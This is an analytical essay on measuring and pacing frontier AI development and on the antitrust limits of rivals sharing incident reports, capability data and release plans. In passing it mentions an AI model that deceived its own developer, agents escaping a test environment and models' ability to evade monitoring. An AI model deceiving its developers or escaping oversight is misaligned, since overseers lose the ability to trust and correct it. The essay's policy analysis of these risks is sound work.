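Any limit on the speed of AI development needs a way to measure that speed. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text once it has finished pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from large amounts of text. A model that is always choosing between four equally likely continuations has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

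*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises Pachocki's proposal that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI also published the loss of its own models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

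OpenAI thus accepted some risk that rivals would speed up, hoping to make an agreement possible. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, "responding in kind". One exchange can't establish a pattern, but it is more encouraging than the record of drug companies, which tend to publish less when their competitors have published more.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A competitor that would slow down only if OpenAI did could see that OpenAI was speeding up. Transparency makes an agreement to slow down easier to keep, but before developers reach one, it may only confirm that everyone is racing.

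Kaplan objected to using loss alone as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, one reason is that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The summary compares loss with a broader index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
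| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that no model's loss could fall below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Loss was also a poor guide to capability among Anthropic's models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Companies could also manipulate the figure by how they arrange their training or format the test. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic raised another weakness. Companies held back by the limit could use the time to find better training methods, and might then advance very quickly once it was lifted.

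The published figures can't yet show which company is ahead. Each company measures loss on its own code, and oaoage notes that outsiders can therefore compare only how steeply the curves fall. An independent evaluator could solve part of this by testing every company's models on the same secret text, but it would have to ensure that none of the text had been in anyone's training data.

Kaplan prefers using several measures together: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what makes a model dangerous, but they are harder to combine into one limit. A company that had reached the limit on only one measure would have a strong incentive to argue that that measure didn't matter.

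### What incident reports can add

An agreement to pace needs frequent, comparable information about how fast each company is moving, including its hidden models. Incident reports rarely contain this, because they describe single events, sometimes long afterwards. One of the six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 had happened eleven months earlier. In the example with a hazard rate of 0.12, pacing would fail with a delay that long. A company that reports nothing may be moving slowly, taking great care or hiding its failures. OpenAI's announcement in August that it had paused some training gave competitors some information about its pace, but they could not verify it.

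Incident reports could still make pacing easier by speeding up safety research. Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety as fixed. Suppose shared lessons raised it from 0.5 to 0.7 in the first example. Keeping pace with safety would then mean giving up less growth, and the hazard rate at which pacing becomes possible would fall from 0.10 to 0.06. At a hazard rate of 0.08, two firms could then either pace or race in equilibrium, whereas before they could only race. But if the same lessons also made running ahead of safety less dangerous, cutting the hazard rate from 0.08 to 0.05, racing would again be the only equilibrium.

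## When shared information becomes collusion

Two developers can keep to a slow pace if each would quickly notice the other speeding up. Companies can also keep prices high this way, so information exchange between rivals raises concerns under antitrust law, which protects competition.

Suppose two suppliers of concrete each earn 10 a month while both charge a high price. A supplier that secretly offers discounts earns 15 a month until its rival finds out. A price war then cuts its earnings to 5 a month for six months. The discounts gain it 5 a month and the price war costs it 30 in total, so discounting pays only if it stays secret for more than six months. If a newsletter publishes both suppliers' actual prices every three months, neither has a reason to offer a discount, and customers pay more.

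### What happened when rivals could see each other's prices

Danish concrete suppliers used to post high list prices and give customers confidential discounts. In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices that customers actually paid at 18 plants, hoping that builders would shop around and push prices down. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices instead rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%.

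The change was clearest around Aarhus, where the plants in the sample supplied almost the whole market. Between April and July 1994, as the first figures came out, prices at four plants there rose by 20–25%. Prices had varied by up to 30% around the average early in the period, but by the end they varied by 2–4%. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the authority published figures for only half of the plants.

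A shortage of concrete is unlikely to explain the price rise, even though Danish construction was recovering from a recession. In 1987, the industry produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using only about 41% of its capacity. Cement also became cheaper. The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group, because the researchers couldn't get earlier prices or prices from other regions. The authority stopped publishing prices in December 1996.

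Chile's petrol stations provide a better comparison, because the government introduced price disclosure region by region. Between March and July 2012, stations began posting their prices on a public website, which they had to update within 15 minutes of any change. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, compared stations in regions that already had the website with stations in regions that did not have it yet. Disclosure raised margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price and taxes) by about 9% on average.

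The effect depended on whether drivers used the website. Luco estimated that margins rose by around 12% in the poorest areas and fell by 4% in the richest. Data from a smartphone app suggest that this was because drivers in richer areas looked up prices more often, so stations there had to compete for them. Disclosure has also lowered prices elsewhere. A study that Luco cites found that signs showing nearby stations' prices cut margins on Italian motorways by 20%. ProMarket, a publication about competition policy, reports that compulsory disclosure lowered fuel prices in Germany by about 2–3% compared with France.

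These studies suggest that information is most likely to weaken competition when rivals use it and customers don't. Incident reports exchanged privately between developers fit that description. Publishing the reports would let customers choose safer products, but in Ding's model public warnings can provoke pursuit. A confidential report to a government office avoids both problems if the office passes on the lesson without the commercial details.

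### Coordinating in public

Companies may also coordinate through what they tell investors. Many countries have leniency laws, which make secret agreements riskier by sparing a cartel member from punishment if it gives evidence against the others. Bourveau, She and Zaldokas (2020), in *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, tested whether American companies responded to these laws by signalling to each other in public. They followed listed companies from 1994 to 2012, comparing industries by how much they traded with countries that adopted such laws.

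After the laws passed, the affected companies removed fewer details from the customer contracts they had to publish. Three American drug companies, for example, stopped redacting their sales contracts after Canada introduced its leniency programme in 1999. In a sample of 1,605 companies, managers also said more about products and markets in calls with financial analysts. Companies that did this more lost a little profit after the laws passed, and the others lost much more.

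Bourveau and colleagues could not observe collusion directly. Companies may instead have disclosed more because investors were worried about tougher competition. But the increase was largest in concentrated industries with similar products, where collusion is easiest.

American regulators have treated some public remarks as invitations to collude. *Is the Cost of Transparency in Financial Markets Corporate Collusion?* (Bourveau, She and Žaldokas, 2020) describes a 2008 call with investors in which the head of the truck rental company U-Haul complained that its main competitor had failed to match its recent move. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, brought a case over such signals.

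### Why a research schedule is harder to coordinate on

A price is a single number, so rivals can compare prices directly and match a discount the day after they see it. Research schedules are harder to compare because they have no common unit. A developer can also keep to its announced release date while secretly training a much stronger model, and its rivals may notice too late to catch up.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on perplexity, which would make it easier for developers to coordinate by giving them one number to watch. That would help them enforce a cartel as well as a safety agreement.

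Companies have colluded over technology before. *Assessment of damages in the district heating pipe cartel* (Møllgaard, 2006) describes European pipe makers who fixed prices, rigged bids and delayed innovation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Engineers from the companies had met regularly to discuss the technology. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

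The diesel case shows how technical cooperation can make products worse for the public. If AI developers compete partly on safety, an agreement between them could give them less reason to exceed a common minimum. An agreement on prices alone might not slow the race, because developers would earn more from each customer and could spend the money on computing power. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner.

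### What American law allows rivals to tell each other

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, without weighing possible benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which compares the benefits to competition with the harm.

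Courts normally apply the rule of reason to an exchange of information on its own, although the exchange can also be evidence of a secret agreement. In Todd v. Exxon (2001), a case about oil companies that compared employees' pay, a federal appeals court explained that an exchange is more suspicious if the information is current or about the future, if it identifies particular companies, if the public can't see it, or if the market has few competitors.

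Applying these tests to AI gives a rough ranking, from lowest risk to highest:

| Information | What a rival learns from it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| A past incident | How a safeguard failed | Low, especially if the report leaves out customers and future products |
| A safety method | How to test or monitor a model | Low, unless developers agree to use only that method or keep newcomers from using it |
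| A capability assessment of an unreleased model | How good a competitor's next product will be | Considerable, but there may be a strong safety reason for sharing it |
| A planned release date | When a competitor will launch its product | High, because rivals can use it to delay their own launches |

Developers can reduce the risk of collusion by sending capability assessments to an independent evaluator, who tells the others only whether a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold. Sharing release dates is harder to justify, because other developers rarely need them to repair a safeguard. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models when they examined each other's systems in 2025.

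Agreeing to stop work is riskier than any of these exchanges. If several developers promise to pause whenever one of their models fails a test, a court could treat the promise as an agreement to restrict output, a classic violation of the Sherman Act. A company that decides on its own to pause does not run this risk.

Two laws offer some protection from antitrust liability. According to Felstead, the one on joint research requires courts to judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. The other, from 2015, exempts companies that share information about cybersecurity threats. It fits the software flaws that OpenAI reported to JFrog quite well, but less clearly covers a report about a model that deceived its own developer.

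Antitrust law is therefore a much smaller obstacle to sharing incidents than to pacing. Unfortunately, the information that would best show rivals how fast a developer is moving also carries more legal risk.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between AI companies or at least allow them. He wanted a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed common federal safety rules but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane also saw no need for a waiver and cited airlines as a precedent.

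Both companies could be right. Developers can probably share safety lessons under existing law, as airlines do. But a common limit on the growth of capabilities would be more like airlines agreeing to fly fewer planes until safety research catches up, which they don't do. Companies would have more reason to want legal protection before signing that kind of agreement.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A report about agents escaping from a test environment would probably qualify, but an agreement to train models more slowly would not be an exchange of information.

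Reports in September left it unclear whether the proposed exemption was still in the annual defence bill. Claims Journal cited a person familiar with the matter who said it was. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators "had secured" it earlier in the year, which suggests that it may since have dropped out. Claims Journal also described the odds of Congress passing any AI proposal before the end of the year as slim.

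Many officials were unsympathetic. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests don't necessarily conflict, since a company might want a law that binds everyone and a temporary agreement until Congress passes one. But the request for a private agreement deserves more suspicion, because the companies would write its terms.

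### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, and they want to represent other subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs argue the companies agreed to slow AI development, mainly when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They argue that subscribers would then get less for their money than they would have under competition. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

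They will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that several executives expressed the same opinion. The U-Haul case shows that public statements can cause legal trouble. But Bourveau and colleagues quote a 2015 ruling on text-message prices in which Judge Richard Posner said that parallel behaviour was not enough if the companies could equally well have acted independently. Lehane's account of several weeks of talks shows that the companies were in contact, although discussing safety is not the same as agreeing to slow down.

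The plaintiffs also need evidence of harm, but there is little public evidence of a coordinated slowdown. METR estimated that Anthropic was still speeding up in October, and OpenAI launched new models in November. OpenAI had begun pausing some training before Amodei's essay, in response to its own models' behaviour.

Even a weak lawsuit could discourage cooperation. A company may spend years defending itself and have to hand over internal messages, so its lawyers have reason to keep engineers from talking to competitors. Felstead argues that uncertainty alone can deter a company from cooperation that a court would have allowed.

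### Guidance or an exemption

The antitrust agencies could reduce the uncertainty by explaining what they will allow. They had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors but withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. Developers can still ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan. In its reply, called a business review letter, the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.

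In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts what the law should do if AI companies agreed to slow down. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One expert warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance because the developers had shown that their own incentives did not lead them to prevent harm. The Chamber chose the experts and did not publish a count of their answers, so the report offers useful arguments but is not a representative survey.

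One expert objected to asking courts to weigh safety against competition at all. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding, saying that low prices would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that the Sherman Act does not let companies avoid competition because they think competition itself is unsafe. Developers who agree to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Those who exchange incident reports can instead say that the reports help them build better products, a benefit that the rule of reason recognises.

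Guidance is easier to change than a law, which matters in a fast-moving industry, but it protects companies less. A business review letter would not stop subscribers from suing, whereas Congress could write an exemption that prevented such suits. For incident sharing, where the legal risk is already low, guidance is probably enough. For an agreement to pace development, companies may reasonably want a law, which could also set the pace itself so that they would not have to agree on it privately. Vinson & Elkins lawyer Evan Miller also thinks there is more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and he describes several existing options in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

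### Whether cooperation protects the leaders

The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat is a business advantage that keeps competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) similarly calls the request a "ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

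Shared safety standards can exclude newcomers even if everyone who writes them is sincere. Suppose the leading developers agree on a set of tests that costs $50 million for each model. Testing one model would take 0.5% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half of it for a company that earns $100 million. A pause in development could also protect the leaders' existing products from a newcomer who was about to overtake them.

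Less competition could make AI less safe if customers could no longer switch to another developer after an accident. The EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. But in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, spreading the same resources over more firms makes a catastrophe more likely. Neither argument shows how many developers would be best.

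Incident sharing is less open to the objection than common standards or pauses. A small developer gains more from a free account of someone else's failure than a large one does, because it lacks the resources to discover every weakness itself, but it has to receive the account. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists only six members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If the most useful lessons stay within such a group, the leaders will spend less than their challengers to reach the same level of safety.

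Leaving one competitor out can weaken competition in other ways too. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studied petrol retailers that shared detailed price data until an antitrust settlement cut one of them off. Competition then weakened, apparently because the excluded retailer could no longer see its rivals' prices and so responded to them more slowly. The result may not apply to safety information, but it is a reason to check who is missing from an exchange as well as what its members share.

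Open membership would address much of the incumbency objection. Developers could give reports to an independent body that removes commercial details and sends the lessons to any developer that can keep them secure. The body could publish the less sensitive lessons, and a government observer could attend its meetings to make sure nobody discusses prices or release dates. These rules would not protect a newcomer from an agreement to pause, so a pause would need a stronger safety case and a fixed end date.
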